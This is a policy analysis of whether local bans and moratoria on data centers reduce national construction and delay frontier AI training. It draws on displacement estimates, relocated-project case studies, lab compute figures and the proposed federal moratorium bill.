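A company that loses a local vote on a data center may drop the project, return with a smaller one or buy land in the next county. The neighbors may count any of these as a win. Total construction falls only if the company gives up and nobody else builds in its place.

### A formula for displacement

Three quantities determine how much construction local refusals prevent:

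*Net reduction = share of projects restricted × share of those that would otherwise be built × (1 − share rebuilt elsewhere)*

Suppose local governments block 20 percent of proposed projects, developers would have finished half of the blocked ones, and they rebuild 60 percent of that half elsewhere. The net reduction is 4 percent of proposed projects (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4). If developers normally finish half of what they propose, total construction falls by 8 percent.

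"Restricted" has to mean that a rule actually stops the project. A pause that exempts the project everyone is arguing about contributes nothing.

Developers propose far more data centers than they build. The first batch of projects in the Texas audit would need about 200 gigawatts, while BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects all American data centers to need 106 gigawatts by 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Many proposals will therefore fail without any opposition, and blocking one of those doesn't change the total capacity built.

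The share of blocked projects rebuilt elsewhere is the hardest to measure. A developer may reappear under another company name, in another state or abroad, or a competitor may build for the customer that the developer lost. Following individual projects reveals only some of these replacements.

### Gas output after the fracking bans

Drillers could not move New York's gas, but they could drill in other states. According to the federal Energy Information Administration, New York's wells produced about 50 billion cubic feet of gas in 2008 and roughly 10 billion in 2023, as old conventional wells ran down. Over the same years, Pennsylvania's output rose from about 200 billion cubic feet to about 7.5 trillion, and national output nearly doubled, from about 20 trillion to about 38 trillion.

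Output might have grown even more without the bans. No study appears to have estimated how much more, but a rough calculation gives the likely size. If New York had produced a tenth as much gas as Pennsylvania, it would have added about 0.75 trillion cubic feet a year, or 2 percent of national output. A fifth as much would have added 4 percent. These figures overstate the loss, because more gas from New York would have lowered prices and led companies in other states to drill less.

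New Yorkers also kept burning more than a trillion cubic feet of gas a year, much of it from Pennsylvania. The ban kept wells out of New York but had little effect on national gas production or on how much gas New Yorkers used. Data center projects should be even easier to move elsewhere than gas drilling.

### How many fewer data centers companies started

Miklian provides the best estimate so far of how local restrictions affect data center construction. The analysis covers the 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. By October 2026, companies had started building 388 of them and cancelled 95, and the other 415 had not gone beyond an announcement.

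For 110 projects, a local government in the project's county adopted a restriction in the month of the announcement or the next five months. Companies had started 18 of these projects (16 percent), compared with 370 of the other 788 (47 percent).

Most of that gap comes from timing. Companies announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so they had at most ten months to break ground on those. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported power capacity, the gap shrank from about 31 percentage points to 7.89. The 95 percent interval runs from 16.75 points fewer starts to 1.99 points more, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

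Multiplying 110 projects by 7.89 percentage points gives about 9 fewer starts among the 898 projects. That is 1 percent of the projects, or a little over 2 percent of the starts that would otherwise have happened. The interval runs from about 18 fewer starts to 2 more.

The gap was wider where there was no recorded opposition before the county's first restriction, contrary to what Miklian expected. Companies had started just one of the 39 projects in this group, and the adjusted gap was 20.16 points. In the other 71 of the 110 cases, opponents had taken some recorded action in the county before the restriction. Companies had started 17 of those projects, and the adjusted gap was only 1.35 points. The group of 39 therefore accounts for nearly all of the nine missing starts.

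Exemptions may explain much of this. Residents often organize when a developer files for a permit, because the filing gives them something specific to oppose. By then the project may be exempt from any pause, as in Birmingham. Miklian's count of restricted projects includes the exempt Nebius site in Independence, Missouri. Excluding that site widens the overall gap slightly, to 8.76 points, and the interval still includes zero.

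Other explanations are possible. Residents may organize most against large, well-funded projects, which are the likeliest to go ahead anyway. Some of the 39 may have faced opposition that none of Miklian's four sources recorded. Some may also have been weak from the start, since companies cancelled 10 of the 39, compared with 14 of the 71. These figures suggest that a pause passed after a developer has applied often comes too late, but they don't show that organizing is useless.

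The order of events also makes it hard to attribute the cancellations to the restrictions. Companies had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects, or 22 percent, compared with 9 percent of the others. But the restriction clearly came first in only 8 of the 24 cases. In 6 cases both happened in the same month, and in 10 the company cancelled first. Public anger may have caused both the cancellation and the vote, or the company may have dropped the project for its own reasons.

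### What the estimate of nine leaves out

Some of the gaps in Miklian's data make restrictions look weaker than they are. The study matches projects to restrictions by county, but a city's ordinance applies only inside the city. In 80 of the 175 matches, the restriction is a city ordinance, so the project may be outside the area it covers. Also, of the 18 projects that started, two began before the restriction, one began after it, and the other 15 have no known start month.

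The estimate also can't include projects that companies never proposed, for example because a developer read about a ban and looked elsewhere. More than half of the counties with restrictions have no recorded project, so the estimate can't capture any deterrent effect there.

Displacement, by contrast, widens the measured gap between restricted and unrestricted counties. If a company drops a project in a restricted county and builds it in the next one, Miklian's method counts a loss in the first and a start in the second, even though the national total is unchanged. The nine missing starts are therefore an estimate of local losses, and the last part of the formula still has to reduce that number to account for projects that moved.

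Only 15 of the 110 projects had a full year of follow-up, which is too few to show how many will eventually go ahead, move or be abandoned. Longer follow-up may settle some of this.

### What Data Center Watch's totals count

News stories about the opposition often quote much larger losses, in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of these figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. It tracks opposition to help clients judge political risks to large data centers, and sells its detailed reports. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, noted that Data Center Watch compiles its data using language models and human analysts.

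| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Late March to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | At least $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some projects twice. The $98 billion in Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* is part of the full-year $156 billion in its *Q3-Q4 2025 Update*. The 2026 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The total fell by nearly half in the second quarter, but the 45 projects were still more than half of the large developments the group began tracking that quarter.

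The dollar values are what developers said they would invest, often over many years, and a few very large projects make up much of the total. One of the 16 projects in Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, accounted for $24.7 billion. Neighbors' lawsuits had delayed it, but its developers had not abandoned it.

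Data Center Watch calls a project *blocked* if officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of opposition. It calls a project *delayed* if the original schedule has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. Only $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked, and the other $46 billion was delayed.

Some of the projects counted as delayed had already won approval. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission refused a permit for a four-story data center in March 2024, but the city council approved the project five months later. Fort Worth's council approved a $750 million campus two months after its zoning commission voted against it. Both projects still count toward the $64 billion. Data Center Watch warns against attributing delays only to opposition, since utilities, regulators and the market also cause them.

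Fewer projects have been counted as cancelled than as blocked or delayed. The climate news site Heatmap found that local opposition led companies to cancel 2 projects in 2023, 6 in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Data Center Watch listed at least 48 projects as blocked or delayed in 2025, about twice as many as Heatmap counted as cancelled. The research firm Sightline had nine cancelled projects in its database in February 2026 and found that most troubled projects were just late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

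Cancellations are still rising quickly. Opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 a year earlier, according to a count by the climate company Relae (formerly Carbon Direct) reported in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). Local governments refused seven outright and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts their combined value at $64 billion, which happens to match Data Center Watch's first total.

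The 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts. Ten years of cancellations at that rate would total at least 47 gigawatts, compared with the 106 gigawatts that all data centers nationwide are forecast to draw in 2035. Nobody knows how much of the cancelled capacity companies would build elsewhere.

### Blocked projects that came back

The largest blocked project in Data Center Watch's first report came back within months. Tract, a Denver company that buys land and prepares it for data centers, applied in November 2023 to rezone about 1,000 acres west of Phoenix. ABC15's *$14 billion West Valley data center project request withdrawn* described a plan for up to 30 buildings with 5.6 million square feet of space. The land was outside city limits, so neighboring Goodyear and Buckeye could not veto the project, but planners in both cities wrote formal letters against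 it, citing the height of the buildings among other objections. Tract withdrew in the spring of 2024, before any public hearing, according to *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study for Carbon Direct.

That August, Tract (2024) announced that it had bought 2,069 acres elsewhere in Buckeye, for as many as 40 data centers with up to 20 million square feet. The new site had about twice the land and more than three times the planned floor space of the earlier project. This time Tract had worked with the mayor and city staff first. The council unanimously approved an agreement that included $50 million from the city toward public infrastructure, according to The Real Deal's *Tract buys 2,100 acres near Phoenix for data centers* (2024).

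Data Center Watch counts a similar proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so it kept the original Tract plan on its list as $14 billion blocked, more than three-quarters of the $18 billion total. Without that plan, the total is about $4 billion. The second site may never reach its planned size, since Tract still has to find buyers and power. Tract might have bought that land even if the first plan had succeeded. But the residents and planners who stopped the first project did not reduce the number of data centers planned for Buckeye.

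A blocked project can move only if another town accepts it, and other developers have tried to move and failed. Provident Realty Advisors withdrew a $1.3 billion project from Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024 after residents objected. It also proposed a data center in neighboring Burns Harbor, where it met steady opposition all summer. It withdrew that proposal too in October, saying it would revise it, but had not done so by March 2025.

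A project can also return to the same site in a different form. After residents objected, DC Blox withdrew a plan in November 2024 for a data center of up to 195,000 square feet near Richmond, Virginia. Three months later it proposed a 65,000-square-foot data center, a third of the original maximum, on part of the same land. The smaller project needed no rezoning.

Some developers withdraw a plan so that they can apply again sooner. In September 2025, Google withdrew its plan for a data center in Franklin Township, Indianapolis, minutes before the council was due to vote. A refusal would have kept it from applying again for a year, but after withdrawing it could reapply in three months. Officials in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, anticipated this move. When the developer Balico asked to withdraw its plan for a data center campus and gas plant, the county board refused by 5 votes to 2 and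 then rejected the project by 6 to 1.

Gutierrez studied 46 projects that opposition had cancelled or stalled by May 2026 and found that the surrounding communities were close to the national middle in income and race. Only 2 of the 46 were in areas with enough low-income residents to meet the EPA's threshold for concern, and 4 met the threshold for people of color. Poorer communities may therefore receive projects that others have turned away. But the study didn't follow the projects to any new sites or compare the 46 communities with places where data centers were approved, so it can't show that this is happening.

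### Whether many refusals at once would raise costs everywhere

A campaigner could accept all of this and still argue that many refusals together reduce how much gets built. Developers choose their best site first. A second choice may be farther from a transmission line, have more expensive power or require a longer negotiation. As more places refuse, developers compete for those that remain, and those communities can ask for more money and stricter conditions. Costs then rise even for projects that nobody opposed, and companies drop the least profitable projects.

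In the formula, this means the share rebuilt elsewhere falls as the share restricted rises. Suppose developers would have finished half of the blocked projects had they been allowed to. If local governments block 5 percent of proposals and developers rebuild 90 percent of that half elsewhere, the net loss is 0.25 percent of all proposals. If governments block 40 percent and developers can rebuild only 50 percent of that half, the net loss is 10 percent. Eight times as many refusals would then cause forty times the loss. If the market works this way, a small effect today wouldn't rule out a much larger one later.

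The formula omits losses from delay. It counts a project that reopens a year later in another county as fully replaced, even though its owners have lost a year of computing. Tract lost about nine months between its first application and the purchase of its second site.

Changing sites, however, costs little compared with building a large data center. Tract paid more than $136 million for the second Buckeye site, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Tract announces 1.8GW data center park in Phoenix, Arizona*. Tract typically spends another $100 million to $150 million preparing a site for sale. Together these come to about 2 percent of the first project's planned $14 billion cost. Few companies would abandon an AI data center over a 2 percent increase, so refusals would have to make sites scarce to limit AI.

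A lack of sites may not be limiting construction at present. Axios reported that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, and Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, warned of larger delays this year. If developers are mainly waiting for power, a refusal in one county may let another project use the grid capacity, transformers and construction crews sooner. Refusals would reduce total construction only if developers ran short of approved sites before they ran short of power.

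Approvals seem to be getting harder to obtain. The real estate firm CBRE now lists them with power and fiber-optic connections as a constraint on the industry (Vincent, 2026, in *CBRE*). Only 1.4 percent of the space in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, so developers have little vacant space to fall back on if projects fail. But construction reached a record in the same period. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest market for construction, although Georgia has dozens of local pauses on data centers. Some building may have moved south because of opposition in Virginia, Northern Virginia's shortage of power, or both.

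*Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, from the campaigners at the AI Now Institute, warns that city and county moratoria may push projects into neighboring areas with weaker protections, and recommends pauses that cover a whole state or region. A state pause would have kept Tract from moving across Buckeye, but not from moving to Nevada or Texas. New York's fracking ban also covered the whole state, and drillers in Pennsylvania supplied the gas. State pauses would reduce national construction only if they covered enough of the places where developers most want to build.

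## What fewer data centers would mean for frontier AI

If enough states paused data center construction for the national total to fall, the strongest models would improve more slowly only if the companies building them ended up with less compute for research and training. These companies use less than half of the world's AI computing, and only a small part of their share goes to the training runs that produce new models. A shortage could therefore hurt many other users before it affected those runs.

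### How data centers make models stronger

Leading AI companies, or labs, use compute to run experiments, train models and serve them to users. They experiment to find which methods work, then produce the model in a final training run. With more compute, a lab can test more ideas before that run, and can train a larger model or train it for longer on more data and practice problems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that labs rent most of their compute, so a blocked data center usually affects a lab by leaving its cloud provider with less to rent out. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the AI industry's computing capacity, usually measures it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak calculating capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

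The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, though labs have disclosed little since early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's data center capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, when the company had the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100 chips. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

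Final training runs use a small share of AI companies' research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and other research. Final runs' share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese labs.

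Serving customers takes much of the remaining compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving. If Anthropic divided its research compute the way OpenAI did, final training runs took about 6 percent of its compute spending. A run occupies a large block of chips for weeks or months, so its share of compute during that time can be much higher.

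### Sites already under construction

The largest AI data center in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it has 1,246 megawatts of IT power, the power available to the computers alone, and compute equal to almost 1.5 million H100s. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power together. With cooling and other equipment, they need 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

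Much larger sites are on the way. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion. These are the five largest by planned size:

| Site | Main user | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
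| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate, New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Together they come to 9.1 gigawatts, more than half the current total for all 99 sites. Epoch AI estimates power from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

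New local restrictions can do little to stop these sites, because their owners usually have vested rights by the time construction starts. One of the biggest campuses due in 2027 is in Cedar Rapids, in Linn County, Iowa, and the county's pause on new applications does not stop a project already under construction. Later phases are more vulnerable to delay, because a half-built campus may still lack an air permit or a grid connection. Texas held up both kinds of approval in 2026.

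Epoch AI found that the compute at the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Based on projects already under way, it expects the largest site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, about 2.5 times what Colossus 2 has now. If the doubling continued, the largest site would have about 5 million by then, so keeping up the recent pace may already depend on sites that nobody has started. According to Epoch AI, large AI campuses have taken between 1 and 3.6 years to go from groundbreaking to a full gigawatt, so a ban passed today would mostly affect the compute that labs expect to use from 2028 onward.

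### What labs cut when compute is short

Labs have already been short of compute in 2026, and they have passed much of the shortage on to customers. Tech Brew (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had scrapped its video model, Sora, partly to free up compute, and had set daily limits for some subscribers. Anthropic was metering use during peak weekday hours, and Google had limited free access to Gemini 3. Even record spending by big technology companies was not buying enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

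Labs also pay more to get compute quickly. Epoch AI estimates that by May, the hourly price of an AI chip had risen about 30 percent during the year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, roughly half its compute spending, on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals, according to its stock market filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that these contracts, along with $2.0 billion in charges for a donation program, turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic can afford such losses for some time, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

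The top labs can also outbid other users for compute. At the end of 2025, the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the computing power of the world's operating AI chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. The chips that the five labs didn't use went to smaller AI companies, recommendation systems and other uses. Labs can also rent compute from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, an older Memphis data center that xAI had built for itself.

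Frontier labs have less room to outbid other users for compute as their own share grows. Epoch AI considers a case in which the top two labs start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80 percent within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry built data centers and made chips. A restriction passed now would start to affect supply at about the time the labs were running out of other users to outbid.

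Serving fewer customers would reduce the revenue that helps fund the next model. Labs also increasingly use their models to do research. Epoch AI found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers has recently doubled about every month. Rijo notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. As research depends more on running models, labs have less room to save computing power by running them less.

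### Ways around a refused site

A lab can get more computing out of the power it already has. The power of the largest site has doubled every ten months, more slowly than its compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These trends imply that computing per megawatt at the record sites grows by about 40 percent a year. Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 790 at New Carlisle. Owners can bring some of that gain to old buildings by replacing the chips, which a zoning ban does not usually prevent. But new chips are expensive. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion is computing hardware.

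Better software and chip designs add to this. In the past year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI. The first figure covers serving models, but a lab that needs fewer chips to serve its customers has more left for training.

Chinese labs show how far a company can get with much less compute. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. This comparison probably understates the value of compute at the frontier. A lab that is catching up can study released models, train on their answers and skip experiments that others have already run. It would have less to copy if the leading labs had less compute.

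Labs can also spread one training run over several sites. This takes dedicated fiber and careful engineering, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and links between cities are slower than links inside a building. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Microsoft has since linked its Fairwater campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin. By Epoch AI's figures, the two campuses together now have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, some 60 percent more than Atlanta alone. A developer that cannot get a gigawatt in one place might accept half a gigawatt at each of two sites, but it would then need approval from two communities.

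Building a power plant on site avoids the wait for a grid connection. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026), a free-market critique of moratoria, cites a 450-megawatt data center that Prime Data Centers has proposed beside a gas plant in Hanover Township, Pennsylvania. The gas plant planned for Tucker County, West Virginia, would be more than three times as large. But on-site power does not overcome a zoning refusal, and it can make one more likely because gas turbines add air pollution to the neighbors' complaints.

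The last option is to build abroad. OpenAI's Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates should reach 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, according to Epoch AI. That is more than any site has today and a little over half of what Meta plans for Hyperion. But few countries could take over much of the American construction. Thirty gigawatts would be about 5 percent of the average load on the U.S. grid but 90 percent of that on the United Kingdom's, according to Epoch AI (2025). China has enough power, but American labs are unlikely to train their best models there.

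### Whether data centers are a choke point

In *Pausing isn't policy*, a response in Asterisk to Senator Sanders's bill, Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the technology nonprofit Public Knowledge, argues against relying on construction limits. Purser argues that controls on nuclear weapons have worked fairly well because a weapons program needs rare materials that governments can track. A data center needs land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and most of these are available in many places. When Singapore paused data centers, Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Purser expects an American moratorium to send construction to places with weaker environmental rules and to reduce the influence the United States gets from having the sites at home.

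Purser also thinks the bill covers too much. It would apply to many ordinary cloud data centers, although AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. This would make the bill a weaker limit on AI, because a frontier lab can usually outbid a bank or a streaming service for the remaining space and power. The United States still has a good deal of control over the most advanced chips, which are the exception in Purser's list. Rules on chips or models would affect AI more directly than rules on buildings.

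The argument that restrictions would slow AI rests on a shortage of power. Epoch AI judged in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, and labs with money to spend are still short of capacity because they lack sites that will have enough electricity soon. An interview in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that a capacity contract does not help until the site has power and permits, though Anthropic has more room for error than smaller labs because it rents from several providers. *As Anthropic's IPO Looms, The Company Faces A Significant Risk* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports an Oxford economist's view that the biggest threat to the company's ambitions comes from county zoning boards and town halls in Ohio, Texas and Georgia.

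The largest sites are also concentrated in a few states. Of the 99 that Epoch AI tracks, 15 are in Texas, 7 in Ohio and 7 in Virginia. Campaigners or politicians in all three want statewide limits. Lasting limits there would affect far more frontier compute than hundreds of pauses in rural counties where nobody plans to build.

Singapore's experience is a weak guide to how limits on data centers would affect frontier AI. Before it paused new data centers, Singapore approved only about 150 megawatts a year, which its neighbors could easily absorb. According to Purser, forecasters expect the Middle East's data center capacity to grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. That increase is less than half of what OpenAI alone might add in 2027.

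Restrictions are more likely to delay frontier AI than to cap it. Purser is right that no single government controls the supply of sites, and that a determined company can usually find one. But sites with a gigawatt of power available within two years are much scarcer than land, so finding one can take a long time. A halt on grid connections, like the one in Texas, could therefore do more than a zoning ban, because it restricts the input that labs find hardest to get.

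### What a one-year delay would cost a lab

A worked example shows how large the delay might be. Outside forecasts put OpenAI at 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and the company's own forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Suppose it has 5.5 gigawatts now and plans to have 12 a year from now, so that it adds 6.5. Suppose also that:

- All the new capacity is in the United States.
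- A given share of it arrives exactly one year late, and OpenAI finds no replacement.
- Compute rises in proportion to power.
- Capacity was due to grow at a steady percentage rate through the year.
- The largest training run always takes the same share of OpenAI's compute.

If 20 percent of the new capacity is delayed, OpenAI ends 2027 with 10.7 gigawatts instead of 12. It would have reached 10.7 gigawatts about 1.8 months earlier under its original plan, so its largest training run is about 1.8 months behind schedule. In general, the delay in months is 12 × ln(planned ÷ actual) ÷ ln(planned ÷ starting), where the capacities are in gigawatts and ln is the natural logarithm.

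| Share of new capacity a year late | Capacity at the end of 2027 | Delay to the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 11.9 GW | About 5 days |
| 10 percent | 11.4 GW | 0.9 months |
| 20 percent | 10.7 GW | 1.8 months |
| 50 percent | 8.8 GW | 4.9 months |
| 100 percent | 5.5 GW | 12 months |

The top row is close to what Miklian's estimate implies for local restrictions so far, a loss of a little over 2 percent of construction starts before counting any replacements built elsewhere. The delay is short because the lab's capacity more than doubles in a year at this rate, so even a large loss sets the lab back only a few weeks or months.

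Allowing for better chips, compute would grow about threefold over the year, and the delay in the 20 percent case would fall from 1.8 months to about 1.6. The delay could disappear if OpenAI protected its largest run. Assuming that final runs take 6 percent of its compute, it could keep them at full size by cutting everything else by about 12 percent, but it would lose customers and run fewer experiments. The delay would be much longer if the late capacity included the one campus where OpenAI planned to do the run. It might last the whole year unless OpenAI could move the run or split it between sites.

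The example also overstates the effect of restrictions passed now, since most of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction. A similar loss in 2028 or 2029 is more plausible. Model strength would also be delayed less than compute, because researchers would keep finding better methods, though more slowly if they had fewer chips for experiments.

The lag does not keep growing if the share of delayed projects stays the same. If a fifth of each year's new capacity arrived a year late, the lab would stay about 1.8 months behind, because the previous year's late projects would open as the next ones were delayed. If developers cancelled that fifth every year instead, the lag would grow toward about 3.4 months and level off. The lab would fall further behind every year only if a restriction slowed its rate of growth. Cutting its growth in power from 2.2 times a year to 2.0, for example,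 would add about six weeks to the lag every year. For that to happen, the share of blocked capacity would have to keep rising, as it might if developers began to run out of places willing to take their projects.

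## Whether local resistance can help win a pause on AI

Local restrictions have probably delayed the largest training runs by a few days at most. Some campaigners hope instead that fights over zoning and electricity bills will build a movement strong enough to make governments pause AI development directly. That could happen even if developers moved every blocked data center to the next county. But a movement that never asked for limits on AI itself could fail to win a pause, even if construction fell.

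### What the federal moratorium bill would do

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on March 25, 2026, combines the two goals. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version on June 24. The Senate bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts if they can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use liquid cooling.

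The bill's test for racks and cooling matters too, though summaries often mention only the 20 megawatts. An ordinary rack draws less than about 10 kilowatts, while a rack of the newest AI chips can draw more than 100. Nat Purser's objection that the bill would halt ordinary cloud computing is only partly right, because a large data center with air-cooled, low-power racks could still go ahead. But many companies now design new buildings for denser equipment, whatever they plan to run.

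The bill is much stricter than most local pauses, which usually exempt projects under way. From the day it became law, construction could not "commence or proceed", so work would stop even on half-built campuses. The bill also forbids upgrades and counts server racks as part of a data center, so companies might be unable to replace old chips, which a zoning ban usually lets them do. Existing data centers could keep running, and labs could keep training models in them.

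To stop companies from building abroad instead, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws, so at first the ban would cover nearly the whole world, including the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI's partners are building a campus. It would not affect chips that China makes for itself.

The halt has no end date. Congress would have to end it expressly, in laws that ensure that:

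- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent job losses;
- new data centers don't raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- new data centers receive no subsidies and create union jobs;
- affected communities can approve or reject each project.

The last condition would give communities a veto even in states like West Virginia, which has taken that power away. A later Congress could still end the moratorium with an ordinary law that met none of the conditions.

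The bill's stated reasons are almost entirely about AI. Only one of the sixteen items in its findings mentions a data center, which Meta is building in Louisiana. Others cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and a 2023 open letter that asked labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, includes threats to "the future of humanity" among the harms to prevent. Three months later, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the legislation tracker LegiScan, lists the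 Senate and House bills as the same, so only the presentation may have changed.

### The bill's chances in Congress

Neither version has left committee. The House bill started with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. In July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee would soon vote on data center energy bills, but not on a moratorium. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) attributed the lack of support partly to members' fear of falling behind China.

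Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November, putting two supporters of a moratorium in line for powerful positions. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium in June (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reports that a month later he was threatening one if Congress did not pass guardrails. Jim McGovern, one of the nine cosponsors of the moratorium bill, is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which bills reach the House floor.

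On November 17, McGovern and other Democrats, including two newly elected members, urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Food & Water Watch, the advocacy group that hosted the event, had also campaigned against fracking, so some of the people and methods of that movement have carried over into the one against data centers.

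The data center issue may have helped some Democrats win. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports a Newsweek analysis which found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported data center development were the most likely to lose. This is weak evidence, because Republicans did badly everywhere and were probably overrepresented among the strongest supporters. But politicians may still conclude that supporting data centers loses votes.

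The moratorium is still unlikely to become law soon. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. President Trump, who remains in office until January 2029, would almost certainly veto a moratorium, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

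Until then, the bill is more useful as a threat, which is how Pallone has used the idea. Democrats plan to introduce many bills on AI and data centers in January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Companies that fear a moratorium might accept a milder law. That law would limit AI or only the effects of data centers, depending on what the movement asks for.

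### The case for building on local fights

One argument for a national moratorium is that towns can't solve the problem alone. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* points out that a data center in one town can raise bills for everyone who shares its utility. It cites an xAI project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affects the same people's air and water. The paper calls for a national halt for a fixed period while states and localities write their own rules, and for a guarantee that federal law would not override stricter local ones. It does not propose a pause on AI.

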